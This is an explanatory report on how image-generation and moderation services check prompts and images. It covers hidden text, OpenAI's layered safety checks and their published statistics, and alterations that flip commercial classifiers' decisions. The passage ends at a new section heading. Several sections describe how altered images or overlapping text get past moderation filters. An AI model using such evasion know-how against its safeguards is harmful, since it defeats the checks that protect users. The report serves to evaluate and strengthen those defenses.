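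A classifier can read the words in an image correctly and still misjudge them if it doesn't understand how people use them. On the memes from Weibo, Gemini-3 flagged no harmless memes but caught only 17% of the hateful ones. Xing and colleagues found that models generally did better on 4chan, where most posts are in English. Language may be only part of the reason, since hate on 4chan often includes open slurs, while hate on Weibo more often concerns national rivalries and current events, which a model needs background knowledge to interpret.

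### When the filter and the model read different text

A service may run its filter and its model as separate programs, which may read different words in the same image. The overlapping texts in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* are an extreme case. A program that works on a small copy of the image would read the shaded text, while one that works on the full-size image would read the outlined text. The filter could then approve one text while the model reads the other.

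One solution is to have the deployed model transcribe the image first and to filter the transcription. This could also expose text that people don't notice, but it requires an extra pass through a large model before the answer can start. In a test by Tu and colleagues, reading one image took 1.08 seconds, which gives a rough idea of the delay.

The transcription can still be incomplete, depending on how the service asks for it. When İncidelen and colleagues simply asked for all the text in the full-size image, GPT-5.6 Luna transcribed 80.3% of the outlined texts correctly. With detailed instructions, it transcribed 99.7% correctly.

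Detailed instructions can also make a model invent text. When the prompt mentioned a second text, Gemini 3.6 Flash returned one for most of the images, but it was right only 0.7% of the time. Most of the second texts the models produced were unrelated to the shaded words. A filter that scored these invented texts could block an image for words that aren't in the image.

A filter meant to protect the model can sensibly use the model's own transcription of the text in an image, because an instruction the model can't read is unlikely to change its answer. That transcription may not be enough to protect people, since a slur they can see in a generated or shared picture is harmful whether or not the model can read it. For the scene images in CamHarmTI, the model's transcription would give the filter almost no text to check.

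### What the remedies cost

Running several OCR engines catches more text when they make different mistakes. If two engines each miss a phrase 22% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will miss it only about 5% of the time. The engines can run simultaneously, so the service waits only for the slowest. But their wrongful blocks add up. If each of three engines caused the service to block a different 1% of harmless images, the service would block 3% of them in total.

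Adding more engines helps less with hidden words and rare scripts, because nearly all models fail on them. None of the six models Tu and colleagues tested read more than 5.2% of the characters hidden in realistic scenes, so a seventh would probably help little.

Giving one model several processed copies of an image alongside the original works better. Adding three copies almost tripled the input but raised the processing time only from 1.08 to 1.43 seconds. The model's scores on three standard image question-answering tests changed by no more than three percentage points. Those scores fell sharply without the original image, so the copies can't replace it.

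Processing the image can also increase false alarms. When Qu and colleagues blurred their images and increased the contrast, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 3% to 70%, but that figure covers only hateful images. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) also includes harmless images with hidden digits, and reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful images caught and the share of harmless ones passed. Random guessing would score 50%. Simple rules based on a single filter reached at most about 60%, partly because they caused false alarms.

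Chen and Soydaner's detector makes six processed versions of each image, learns how much to rely on each and on the original, and compares them with a library of known slurs and symbols. It reached a balanced accuracy of 93.2% on 1,170 test images, missing 41 hateful ones and wrongly flagging 17 harmless ones, or about 9% of the harmless images. It needs more computation than a single pass, and they found that it did worse on families of symbols absent from its training.

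Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, takes effort beforehand but needn't slow the finished model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 500 CamHarmTI posts of each type, changing only the part that processes images. Recognition rose by an average of 56 percentage points across the two models and three types of hidden text. For words formed by scene elements, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 0.5% to 89%. The models' general abilities stayed about the same. Putting three examples in the prompt made almost no difference to the three models tested that way.

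However, the same process produced the training and test images, so the models might do worse on other kinds of hidden text. Because all the CamHarmTI posts are harmful, the results don't include a false positive rate.

Qu and colleagues included harmless images when they fine-tuned a classifier. It achieved 93.1% precision and 94.7% recall on a test set that was about half hateful, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless images. On a service where hateful images are rare, most of its flags would therefore be wrong.

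The harmless images in these two tests showed things like digits, apples and chairs. Real services also receive newspaper photographs of a swastika painted on a synagogue, history lessons that reproduce propaganda posters, and counter-speech, which may repeat a slur to argue against it. A detector that only looks for known symbols and slurs will flag all of these. As detectors get better at finding hidden hate, they will also flag more reporting and teaching about it, unless a later step checks why someone is showing the image.

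A multimodal classifier that receives both the image and the post could be that later step. The delay can be small, since *SafeVision* takes less than a tenth of a second per image. Accuracy is a bigger problem, because adding the post's text made GPT-4o and Gemini-3 flag more harmless memes. None of the tests described here measured wrongful flags on news, education or counter-speech separately, so a company would have to collect such examples and test its own filter on them.

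Chen and Soydaner recommend keeping a human reviewer involved. Their system can show the reviewer which known slur or symbol it matched and which version of the image it relied on most. This makes a false match easier to spot, but the reviewer still has to read the post to decide whether it spreads the message or reports on it.

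## How prompts and images are checked before a result is shown

OpenAI's image generators have used much the same series of checks since GPT-4o image generation launched in March 2025. The system cards for Images 2.0 (April 2026) and Images 2.5 (September 2026) describe the checks in order and report their test results.

### The checks in order

The first check happens before the image generator receives the request. OpenAI used classifiers for this check in Images 2.0. For Images 2.5, it says language models compare the request with its policies.

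If the request passes, a safety reasoning model checks all the text and images that go into the image generator. The text may have changed since the first check. In thinking mode, for example, a request for a poster about a local election could reach the generator with names and dates added from a web search.

OpenAI's Images 2.5 card describes a joint analysis of uploaded images and edit requests. For example, someone might upload a staff photograph of a teacher and ask for prison clothes and a height chart in the background. The photograph is harmless by itself, and the same request would be harmless for a picture of a cartoon burglar, but together they produce a fake mugshot of a real person. The Images 2.0 card mentions checks on both kinds of input but no combined analysis, so this step is either new or newly described.

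The safety reasoning model then checks the finished image before the user sees it. If the user asks for another change, that image becomes an input, and the model checks it again along with the new request.

OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card describes similar checks for video, covering the prompt, frames from the finished video and a transcript of its audio. A video requires more checking than an image because one violent second in an otherwise harmless clip can break the rules.

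### How a safety reasoning model applies a policy

OpenAI calls its internal safety reasoning model Safety Reasoner. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model based on the same approach, so outsiders can study the approach. It classifies only text, according to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), so a developer would have to convert an image to text before using the model to check it.

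The model returns each decision with its reasoning about how the policy applies. For example, a policy might ban pictures showing how to assemble a gun but allow museum displays, film scenes and news photographs. Given a description of a labelled rifle diagram, the model would have to determine whether the labels explain how to put the parts together or just name them for museum visitors.

A traditional classifier learns the policy only indirectly, from thousands of examples that people have labeled according to it. If the company later decides to ban realistic pictures of election officials destroying ballots, it has to collect and label examples of such pictures and usually retrain the classifier. With a safety reasoning model, the company can add a paragraph to the policy and apply the new rule to the next request.

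Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* lists situations that suit this approach, including new or changing harms, subjects too complex for a small classifier, and harms for which a company has too few examples to train one. OpenAI also uses this flexibility when it launches a product, often starting with stricter policies and more computing power to apply them, then adjusting the policies as it learns about the actual risks.

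Because the policy is ordinary text, one organisation can write it and others can use it. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced teen safety policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

A written policy helps only if the model applies it consistently. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for judgments that matched the correct labels. Its technical report compares models on two public sets of text using the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

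F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is high only when both are high, so a model can't do well by flagging everything or almost nothing.

| Model | F1, ToxicChat | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 81.3% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.9% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.7% | 80.4% |
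| gpt-oss-20b | 75.9% | 78.7% |

The last two rows show the general-purpose models from which OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard. Training them to apply policies raised their scores by 2.5 to 4.2 percentage points. The larger version did no better than the smaller one, despite being about six times the size. This matters for live checks because a smaller model is faster and cheaper to run. But both test sets contain only text, so the scores don't measure how well Safety Reasoner judges images.

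Google's ShieldGemma 2 takes an image and a policy and scores how likely the image is to violate the policy, without reasoning through the policy first. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) sets out three default policies, which cover sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence and gore. The dangerous content policy covers images that help or encourage people to do real-world harm, such as building explosives.

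Developers using ShieldGemma 2 can choose among its three default policies or write their own. They will probably need to write some, because the defaults don't cover hate or fake pictures of politicians, both of which OpenAI tests for. The model may be less accurate on a policy unlike those it was trained on, so developers would have to test each new one.

### Combining fast and slow checks

Using a reasoning model to check every request takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power in some launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, the company therefore first runs a small, fast classifier to find related content, and its reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, reviews only that content.

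This arrangement produces different errors from one in which any single check can block a request. Suppose the fast classifier flags 98% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones. The slow model flags 95% of the dangerous requests it reviews and 2% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The slow model reviews only what the fast one picks out | 93.1% | 0.1% |
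| Both check everything, and either can block | 99.9% | 6.9% |

In the first arrangement, a request is blocked only if both models flag it. Wrongful blocks are rare, but the slow model can't catch anything the fast one missed. The second arrangement, in which either model can block a request, misses almost nothing but blocks about one harmless request in 14. OpenAI's main checks on image requests follow the second arrangement, since a block at any stage stops the picture from reaching the user.

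### How the checks on Images 2.0 did

In OpenAI's adversarial test of Images 2.0, a model graded each image ten times, and the consensus determined which images violated the policy. OpenAI then worked out which of the violating images each check would have caught.

The published totals for each check are enough to work out how their catches overlapped:

| Violating images | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
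|---|---|---|
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
| Caught only by the image check | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Total | 685 | 464 |
| Expected misses if the checks failed independently | 20 | 56 |

The prompt check runs first, before the model generates an image. In instant mode, it would have stopped 529 of the 685 violating images, and the image check would then have caught 129 of the remaining 156.

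The image check matters more than the prompt check. With both in place, 0.87% of all attempts in instant mode showed the user a violating image. That figure would have been 2.8% without the prompt check and 5.0% without the image check.

The last row of the table comes from a simple calculation. In instant mode, the image check missed 87 of the 685 violating images, and the prompt check missed 156. If missing an image with one check had nothing to do with missing it with the other, the expected number missed by both would be:

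685 × (87/685) × (156/685) ≈ 20

The actual number was 27, which means the prompt check missed 31% of the images that the image check had missed, compared with 23% of all violating images. This is weak evidence that the two checks tend to miss the same images, because a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty even if the checks failed independently.

In thinking mode, the same calculation predicts 56 misses, and the actual number was 58. A different mix of images could explain why the overlap almost disappears. When a collection contains both blatant and subtle violations, both checks tend to catch the blatant ones and miss the subtle ones. If thinking mode's training removed mainly the blatant violations, the remaining cases would be more uniformly difficult, and the two checks' misses would overlap less.

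### Why lower recall didn't mean more unsafe pictures

The checks caught a smaller share of the violations in thinking mode, but users would have seen about the same share of violating pictures in both modes. That share depends on how many the model produces as well as how many the checks miss:

- Instant mode: 22.0% violating × 3.9% missed ≈ 0.87% of all images
- Thinking mode: 6.7% violating × 12.5% missed ≈ 0.84% of all images

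Thinking mode produced violating images about 3.3 times less often, but the checks missed them about 3.2 times more often, so the share of violating images that got past the checks was nearly unchanged. Thinking mode would look much more dangerous if judged by recall alone, or much safer if judged by the share of violating images before the checks.

Most of the fall in recall came from the prompt check, which caught 77% of violating images in instant mode and 48% in thinking mode. The image check's recall fell less, from 87% to 77%. The prompt check may have missed more partly because thinking mode adds details that weren't in the user's prompt. Checking the finished image therefore matters more as generators plan more of the image.

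The thinking-mode figures are less certain than they would be if each of the 6,944 images came from a different prompt. OpenAI ran the same 3,112 prompts more than once to find enough violations, so one difficult prompt could account for two or three of the 58 misses.

The grader is a bigger source of uncertainty in both modes. If it misses the same violations as the safety reasoning model, such as a coded hate symbol, those images count as safe and the published recall is too high. Independent human graders could find such cases, but OpenAI reports only the automated grading.

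### Images 2.5 and the problem of comparing cards

OpenAI tested two versions of Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare, and ran Images 2.0 on the same prompts for comparison.

| Outcome of the test prompts | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe image | 75.2% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| Blocked | 23.1% | 21.9% | 19.2% |
| Unsafe image shown | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |

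Both new versions showed users fewer unsafe images than Images 2.0, but the differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts and counts only the prompts where their outcomes differ. There were few such prompts because unsafe images rarely reached the user. The new versions may be slightly better than Images 2.0 at preventing this, or about the same.

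Both newer models produced safe images for more of the adversarial prompts, and the increase was statistically significant for each. The checks therefore had fewer images to block.

The 1.64% for Images 2.0 is almost twice the 0.87% in its own card. Both figures are for the same model, so the difference must come from the test or from changes to the system around the model. The two cards also define their outcomes differently. The earlier one counts violating images that the model actually drew and reports whether the checks would have caught them, while the later one sorts every prompt into one of three outcomes. The only direct comparison favors Images 2.5, although it would look worse than Images 2.0 if Sunburst's 1.09% were compared with the older 0.87%.

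OpenAI has also changed what it counts as a harmful image. In both cards, it describes moving from matching images to a list of categories towards judging whether they could do real harm. Under the older approach, a bloody image from a surgery textbook might count as gore. Figures from before and after such a change measure different things, even if the prompts stay the same.

The next table breaks the results down by category to show where the checks are weakest. Its last column is the number of blocked prompts divided by the number that were either blocked or led to an unsafe image being shown. This treats every blocked prompt as one that would have produced an unsafe image.

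| Category | Unsafe shown, Images 2.0 | Unsafe shown, Sunburst | Unsafe shown, Flare | Share of unsafe attempts blocked, Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 99% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 96% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 96% |
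| Abuse | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 94% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 78% |
| Other | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 94% |

The checks stopped nearly all sexual content but only about 78% of unsafe attempts in the wrongdoing category. The lower figure isn't surprising, because nudity is usually visible in the picture, but whether a picture helps someone commit fraud may depend on small print or on what the person plans to do with it.

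The zeros for extremism are limited evidence of a low failure rate, because the percentages are consistent with a set of just 39 prompts, on which Images 2.0 would have failed once. A system that failed on 5% of such prompts would still have about a one in seven chance of passing all 39.

If every attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, someone who tried about 63 adversarial prompts would have a roughly even chance of getting at least one unsafe picture. Real attempts aren't independent, since many prompts would fail however often someone repeated them. But people can also learn from their failures, which a fixed set of prompts doesn't capture. Researchers outside OpenAI have obtained sexualised and violent images from ChatGPT despite its checks, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. Such failures are one reason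 OpenAI also reviews conversations afterwards and suspends some accounts.

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it. The results for 2.0 and 2.5 may not carry over to the new version. According to OpenAI, Images 2.6 generates images 50% faster than before, and its Flare version can produce a low-quality image in as little as six seconds. This speed makes the time spent on checks more noticeable, since a two-second check would add a third to a six-second wait.

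### The biology policy for images

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three areas of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It dismissed the last two for Images 2.0 because an image model can't write and run code. Biological risk was harder to dismiss because a clear diagram can explain a laboratory procedure better than a page of text.

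After the expert warned about the model's infographics, OpenAI treated the model as if it had reached the "high" capability level in biology. The image policy it wrote in response covers both uploaded and generated images, and generation stops if the safety reasoning model flags either. Checking uploads matters because someone could submit an incomplete diagram and ask for the missing steps.

OpenAI tested this policy on 772 images but didn't publish the precision or recall, so readers can't tell whether the check catches 99% of dangerous diagrams or 80%. It also didn't say how many of the images were harmless, which readers need to know to interpret precision, since any flag is correct if every image is dangerous. Harmless images that resemble dangerous diagrams, such as a textbook drawing of how a virus enters a cell, would be the most useful for measuring wrongful blocks.

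OpenAI kept the biology policy for Images 2.5 as a precaution, although neither version reached the "high" level when it answered test questions inside a picture.

That caution seems reasonable because the two cards report different kinds of evaluation. The expert who examined images from 2.0 considered whether they could help a novice, while the later test measured whether the model could answer difficult questions. A model could do badly on such questions and still draw a clear, accurate diagram of a well-known procedure.

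### Google, ByteDance and Microsoft

Outsiders can download Google's ShieldGemma 2 and test it themselves. Safety Reasoner runs only on OpenAI's computers, so outsiders have to rely on the company's figures or test the whole service.

XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* describes an outside test of two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. On T2ISafety, a set of prompts for testing the safety of image generators, Nano Banana Pro gave safe results 52% of the time, compared with 40% for Seedream 4.5. Both did badly on violence and disturbing content.

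XSafeAI also found that Nano Banana Pro tended to change harmful requests so that they produced milder pictures, while Seedream 4.5 relied on blocking them. When a request got past Seedream's filters, the picture was often highly toxic. A system that relies only on filters has no other way to make the picture milder when they fail. OpenAI's thinking mode is closer to Nano Banana Pro's approach.

The 52% for Google's generator and the 99% for OpenAI's came from different prompts and different rules for deciding what counted as safe, so it would be wrong to conclude from them that Google's is far less safe. A fair comparison would require running the same prompts through both services and using the same graders.

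Microsoft's OCR check on finished images is narrower than OpenAI's check, which covers the whole picture as well as any writing in it.

### How often the checks block harmless requests

Neither of OpenAI's cards reports how often the checks block acceptable requests, which is the most important number missing from them. Results for ShieldGemma 2 show how much this number can affect the assessment of a safeguard. In the test by Panchal and colleagues described earlier, it flagged 93.6% of the unsafe images (its recall), and 65.0% of the images it flagged were unsafe (its precision). But 683 of the 1,054 test images were unsafe, so a program that flagged every image would also have had a precision of about 65%. Together, these figures imply that ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged about 93% of the harmless images. It barely distinguished safe images from unsafe ones on that set, though it may do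 much better on other images or with a different threshold.

OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to do the same calculation for its own checks. In the instant-mode test of Images 2.0, the grader found nothing wrong with 2,427 of the 3,112 images, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of those the checks would have blocked. Even that number would need careful interpretation, because the prompts were meant to cause violations, and refusing one isn't clearly a mistake even if the resulting image was acceptable.

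The Images 2.5 card has a similar gap. It groups all blocked prompts under unsafe generations and defines them as prompts that the checks blocked so that no image appeared. A block therefore seems to count as a success even if the image would have been acceptable.

OpenAI measured wrongful refusals in its 2025 addendum on GPT-4o, where its figures showed that adding refusals by the chat model more than doubled them. A similar test for the newer generators would need harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a poster about breast cancer screening or an illustration of a battle for a history lesson.

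Without such figures, the public evidence consists mostly of individual complaints. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that the API had blocked a picture of two women presenting an aerobics programme. The error message listed the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual", so the block came after the request had passed the earlier checks and the model had drawn the picture. The developer also said that ChatGPT always completed the request. If so, OpenAI may apply different thresholds in the API and ChatGPT, or the finished pictures may have differed enough to change the result.

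## How image classifiers cope with altered and unfamiliar pictures

A classifier can give opposite results for two pictures that a person would describe in the same words. It learns statistical features of its training images, such as contours and colours that often occur in violent pictures, and uses them to calculate a score. An alteration can weaken those features even when a person can still clearly see what the picture shows.

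*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reports that older image classifiers relied more on local shapes, the small contours within an object, than on surface texture. Many researchers had believed that texture mattered most. The team suppressed one kind of visual information at a time in pictures of everyday things, such as airplanes and knives. A network with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without most of the texture, but only 28% when the team disrupted local shapes. People kept 76% under the same disruption, although they saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. The same type of network kept 62% after modern training, so much of the weakness came from how developers had trained it.

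A lower score changes the decision only if it falls below the threshold. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that a nudity detector's confidence fell from 0.77 on clean generated images to 0.68, 0.51 and then 0.25 as the distortion increased. The decision would flip at the first step with a threshold of 0.7, but only at the last step with a threshold of 0.5. If an image starts just above the threshold, a change that hardly anyone would notice can flip the decision.

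It's hard to tell by eye which alterations to a picture will make a model less accurate. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about pictures in 133 altered conditions. Depending on the model, 64% to 90% of the mild alterations lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, but the worst mild one lowered it by 6 to 11 points. One alteration that strongly changed a picture's appearance lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 points, while a subtler one lowered it by 8.1. These weren't moderation tasks, but the results suggest that a company should also test its classifier on pictures that look only slightly altered.

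### An audit of three commercial services

In July 2026, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, reported a test of moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google. They sent about 600,000 queries and used seven ordinary alterations, none of which required any knowledge of how the services worked. Their main measure was the share of initially flagged images that a service passed after an alteration:

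Flip rate = (images flagged before and passed after) / (images flagged before)

The team compared all three services on 1,000 pornographic images. One fixed alteration reversed 44% of one service's decisions to flag an image (about 423 of 962), 8% of OpenAI's (74 of 912) and 6% of the third service's (62 of 985). Two other fixed alterations each reversed between 1% and 4% of these decisions at each service.

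The remaining four alterations were adjustable, and they flipped more decisions as Alecci and colleagues allowed larger changes. Some decisions flipped after a slight change to the image and others only after a strong one, as one would expect if the images' classifier scores started at different distances from the threshold. The team limited the changes with a computed similarity score, which is only a rough guide to whether people could still recognise the picture's content.

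The flip rate measures a service's stability separately from its accuracy, because it starts from the service's own decisions. It therefore leaves out harmful images that the service missed from the start and harmless ones that it flagged only after an alteration. It also depends on the cut-offs that the team chose for Amazon's and Google's services, which don't return a simple yes or no. Different cut-offs could have changed the ranking.

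OpenAI's service did worse on other images. The alteration that flipped 8% of its decisions on pornographic images flipped 35% of its decisions on sexual, violent and self-harm images from *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a collection of about 10,000 pictures. One possible reason is that the pornographic images were mostly blatant, while the broader collection had more borderline cases.

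On the Hateful Memes dataset, the figure was 21%, but this is weak evidence about how well OpenAI's service copes with altered hateful memes. The service doesn't score images for hate, so the 1,337 of 11,605 memes it initially flagged must have triggered another category, such as violence.

Self-harm images were the most affected of the three categories tested, followed by sexual and then violent ones. A second study, *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026), offers a possible explanation. It compared moderation tools with human judgments of 1,500 generated images. Given one self-harm image and one other image picked at random, OpenAI's service would score the self-harm image higher about 95% of the time. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, it caught only 14 of the 94 self-harm images (14.9%).

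The service could therefore tell these images apart, but it scored most of them below the threshold. If the images it flagged scored only just above the threshold, a small alteration could easily push them below it. Lowering the threshold for self-harm might help, but it would also produce more false positives.

Alecci and colleagues tested moderation services without the other checks that surround a leading image generator. OpenAI tested several checks together in its evaluations of ChatGPT Images, and unsafe images reached the user for 1% to 2% of adversarial prompts. But those evaluations varied the prompts and didn't measure the effect of altering uploaded images, so the two sets of results can't be combined into a failure rate for altered uploads to ChatGPT. The audit by Alecci and colleagues matters most to small companies that use a moderation service as their only check.

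### Pictures unlike the training images

A classifier can also fail on unaltered pictures that differ from those it was trained on. Qu and colleagues found that two classifiers trained on real photographs did worse on generated sexual images than on real ones. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, fell from 0.78 to 0.68 and from 0.65 to 0.60. A classifier trained only on generated images scored higher on generated images (0.82) than on real ones (0.69). The classifiers trained on photographs often missed artistic depictions of nudity or violence. Generated images also tended to get less confident scores, which made the classifiers' decisions on them easier to flip.

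Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that hate and stereotypes are even harder to detect. The table gives each tool's recall on images that people had judged harmful.

| Tool | Recall, hate | Recall, stereotypes | Recall, violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.3% | 8.2% | 68.6% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 6.8% | 0.0% | 63.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 56.0% | 31.7% | 37.2% |

OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma have no category for hate or stereotypes in images, so the team counted a flag in any category as a catch. Some of the hateful images may therefore have been flagged for other reasons. ShieldGemma caught 56% of the hateful images, but only 22% of the images it flagged were hateful. Some of the others were violent or sexual images that it was right to flag, so the 22% understates its general precision.

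The human labels are also less certain for these categories. All eight annotators had a Greek cultural background, and they agreed less about hate and stereotypes than about violence. People elsewhere might object to different pictures. For *Going PLACES* (2026), participants in the Global South submitted generated images they considered harmful, and ShieldGemma 2 passed 55.5% of them. It did worst on images that participants had labelled sexually explicit, which its default policies cover, so missing categories can't fully explain the result.

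Results can look much better on a different mix of images. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), OpenAI's service agreed with human labels on 89.2% of 400 generated images, while two older classifiers agreed on 59.0% and 73.5%. The service could still have done poorly on hateful images if the sample contained few of them.

### Harmful combinations of harmless things

A picture of a syringe with white powder can suggest drug use, even though each is ordinary on its own. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 51 such pairs, generated images of them, and tested how well existing filters recognised the results. The false positive rates below are calculated from their published accuracy and recall.

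| Filter | What it checks | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common detector of explicit images | Image | 0.60% | about 0% |
| MultiHeaded | Image | 21.46% | about 1% |
| PerspectiveVision | Image | 24.74% | about 1% |
| LlavaGuard | Image | 46.86% | about 1% |
| Q16 | Image | 52.93% | about 1% |
| NSFW-T | Typed prompt | 83.07% | about 35% |
| Q16 and NSFW-T together | Image and prompt | 92.10% | about 35% |

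The first detector failed almost completely because it looks for explicit content, and these images contain almost none. The best image filter still missed nearly half of them. The 92.10% came from an ensemble, which combines the results of several classifiers, and it depended heavily on the typed prompt. A platform that receives only the finished picture has no prompt to check, so the 52.93% is more relevant in that case.

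The ensemble also wrongly flagged about a third of the safe images. Nearly all of these errors came from the prompt filter, since adding Q16 raised recall by nine percentage points without noticeably increasing false positives. But the test had about ten times as many harmful images as safe ones, so the false positive rates are less certain than the recall figures.

Whether a filter should block all of these pictures is debatable. One pair is a child and an arcade, which Zhang and colleagues treat as suggesting underage gambling, though many families would see a normal afternoon out. A filter that flagged every such picture would score well on this test but would frustrate many parents.

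### Training on more varied images

Developers can add altered and unfamiliar images to a classifier's training data. Qu and colleagues made PerspectiveVision by fine-tuning LLaVA, a general vision-language model, on their mixture of real and generated images. They then altered images that each model had classified correctly. LLaVA still classified about 67% to 73% of the altered images correctly, while PerspectiveVision managed 95% on the same collection and 91% on another. However, PerspectiveVision caught only a quarter of the harmful combinations, so a classifier that withstands alterations can still miss what a picture means.

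Zhang and colleagues trained the classifiers on these pairs. PerspectiveVision's recall rose from 25% to 85% when the test contained new pictures of pairs it had trained on, but only to 70% when the pairs were new. MultiHeaded reached 91% on familiar pairs and 68% on new ones. Some of what the classifiers learned carried over to new pairs, but they had also memorised particular ones. New memes and events keep creating more pairs, so developers would need to update the training data regularly.

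OpenAI uses a repeated process of this kind, according to its *omni moderation information for developers*. The process combines real data stripped of identifying details, examples chosen to teach the model the most, expert labels and synthetic data.

Training on altered examples can make a classifier worse on ordinary content. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), a study of text classifiers, found that this training lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 6 to 11 percentage points on one dataset. On another dataset, accuracy on unaltered text did not fall, and accuracy on altered text improved greatly. Image classifiers may behave differently, but developers should measure accuracy on both altered and unaltered images before they replace a working model.

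### Checking several versions or using several classifiers

A service can also make several slightly different copies of an image, classify each one and combine the results. *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (2026) takes a majority vote, while *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) averages the model's predictions. *SS-TPT* (2026) scores the copies to identify the reliable ones. All three methods are for general image tasks, so their benefit for moderation is uncertain.

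The error rates depend heavily on how the service combines the results. Suppose a classifier misses each copy of a harmful image 30% of the time and wrongly flags each copy of a harmless one 5% of the time, with independent errors. With five copies, a majority vote would miss 16% of harmful images and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones. Blocking the image if any copy is flagged would miss only 0.2% of harmful images, but it would block 23% of harmless ones.

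The real benefit is probably smaller, because all five copies come from the same upload. If someone altered the picture before uploading it, every copy still contains the alteration. Checking five copies also takes about five times as much computing power.

Different classifiers tend to make different mistakes. Saxena and colleagues found that each family of models had its own pattern of weaknesses, and that larger models weren't consistently more robust. In the audit, the alteration that flipped 44% of one service's decisions flipped only 8% of OpenAI's. If those errors were independent, fewer than 4% of images flagged by both services would get past both after the alteration. The figure could be higher if the same images tend to flip at both.

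### Sending uncertain images to a slower model or a person

A fast classifier can also send only its uncertain cases to a slower model or a human reviewer. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, this works only if the fast model's confidence is well calibrated, so that decisions made with 90% confidence, for example, are right about 90% of the time. An overconfident model keeps hard cases that it should have passed on, and nobody notices the errors.

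Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second, simpler model to estimate whether a multimodal model's moderation decision was correct. It uses signals such as the probabilities that the first model assigned to its possible answers. The decision to involve a person then depends on cost, and in its simplest form the rule is:

Send to a person if (chance of error) × (cost of an error) > (cost of a review)

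For example, if a review costs $0.50 and an error costs $10, the service should send any decision with more than a 5% chance of being wrong to a reviewer. Bachar and colleagues report that their method balances accuracy and cost better than existing ways of estimating uncertainty. However, they based the cost of an error on lost customers. A company that also counted harm to the people in the pictures would send more cases to reviewers.

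Their system also separates uncertainty about the evidence, such as a blurred video frame, from uncertainty about the policy. It sends unclear evidence to senior reviewers, while the company responds to gaps in the policy by revising its rules or retraining the model. They found that asking the model to reason step by step made it overconfident and its confidence scores less well calibrated. A company that uses a safety reasoning model should therefore check the model's confidence scores before using them to decide which cases need human review.

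*AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) found that human reviewers were still more accurate than multimodal models, especially on cases that depended on context. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

Confident errors are the hardest to catch this way. In the two-stage system that Panchal and colleagues built, an altered image would get a closer look if the first stage gave it an uncertain score, but not if the alteration made a harmful image without text score as clearly safe. A company can estimate how often this happens by having people review a small random sample of the images that its classifier confidently passed.

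## How misuse is found across many requests and accounts

The checks described so far mostly judge one request or one image by its content. A service can find other misuse by comparing images with ones investigators have already identified, or by looking at what an account has done over days or weeks. The most established system is for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), where companies use shared lists of known images and send reports to a central US organisation.

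### Matching known images

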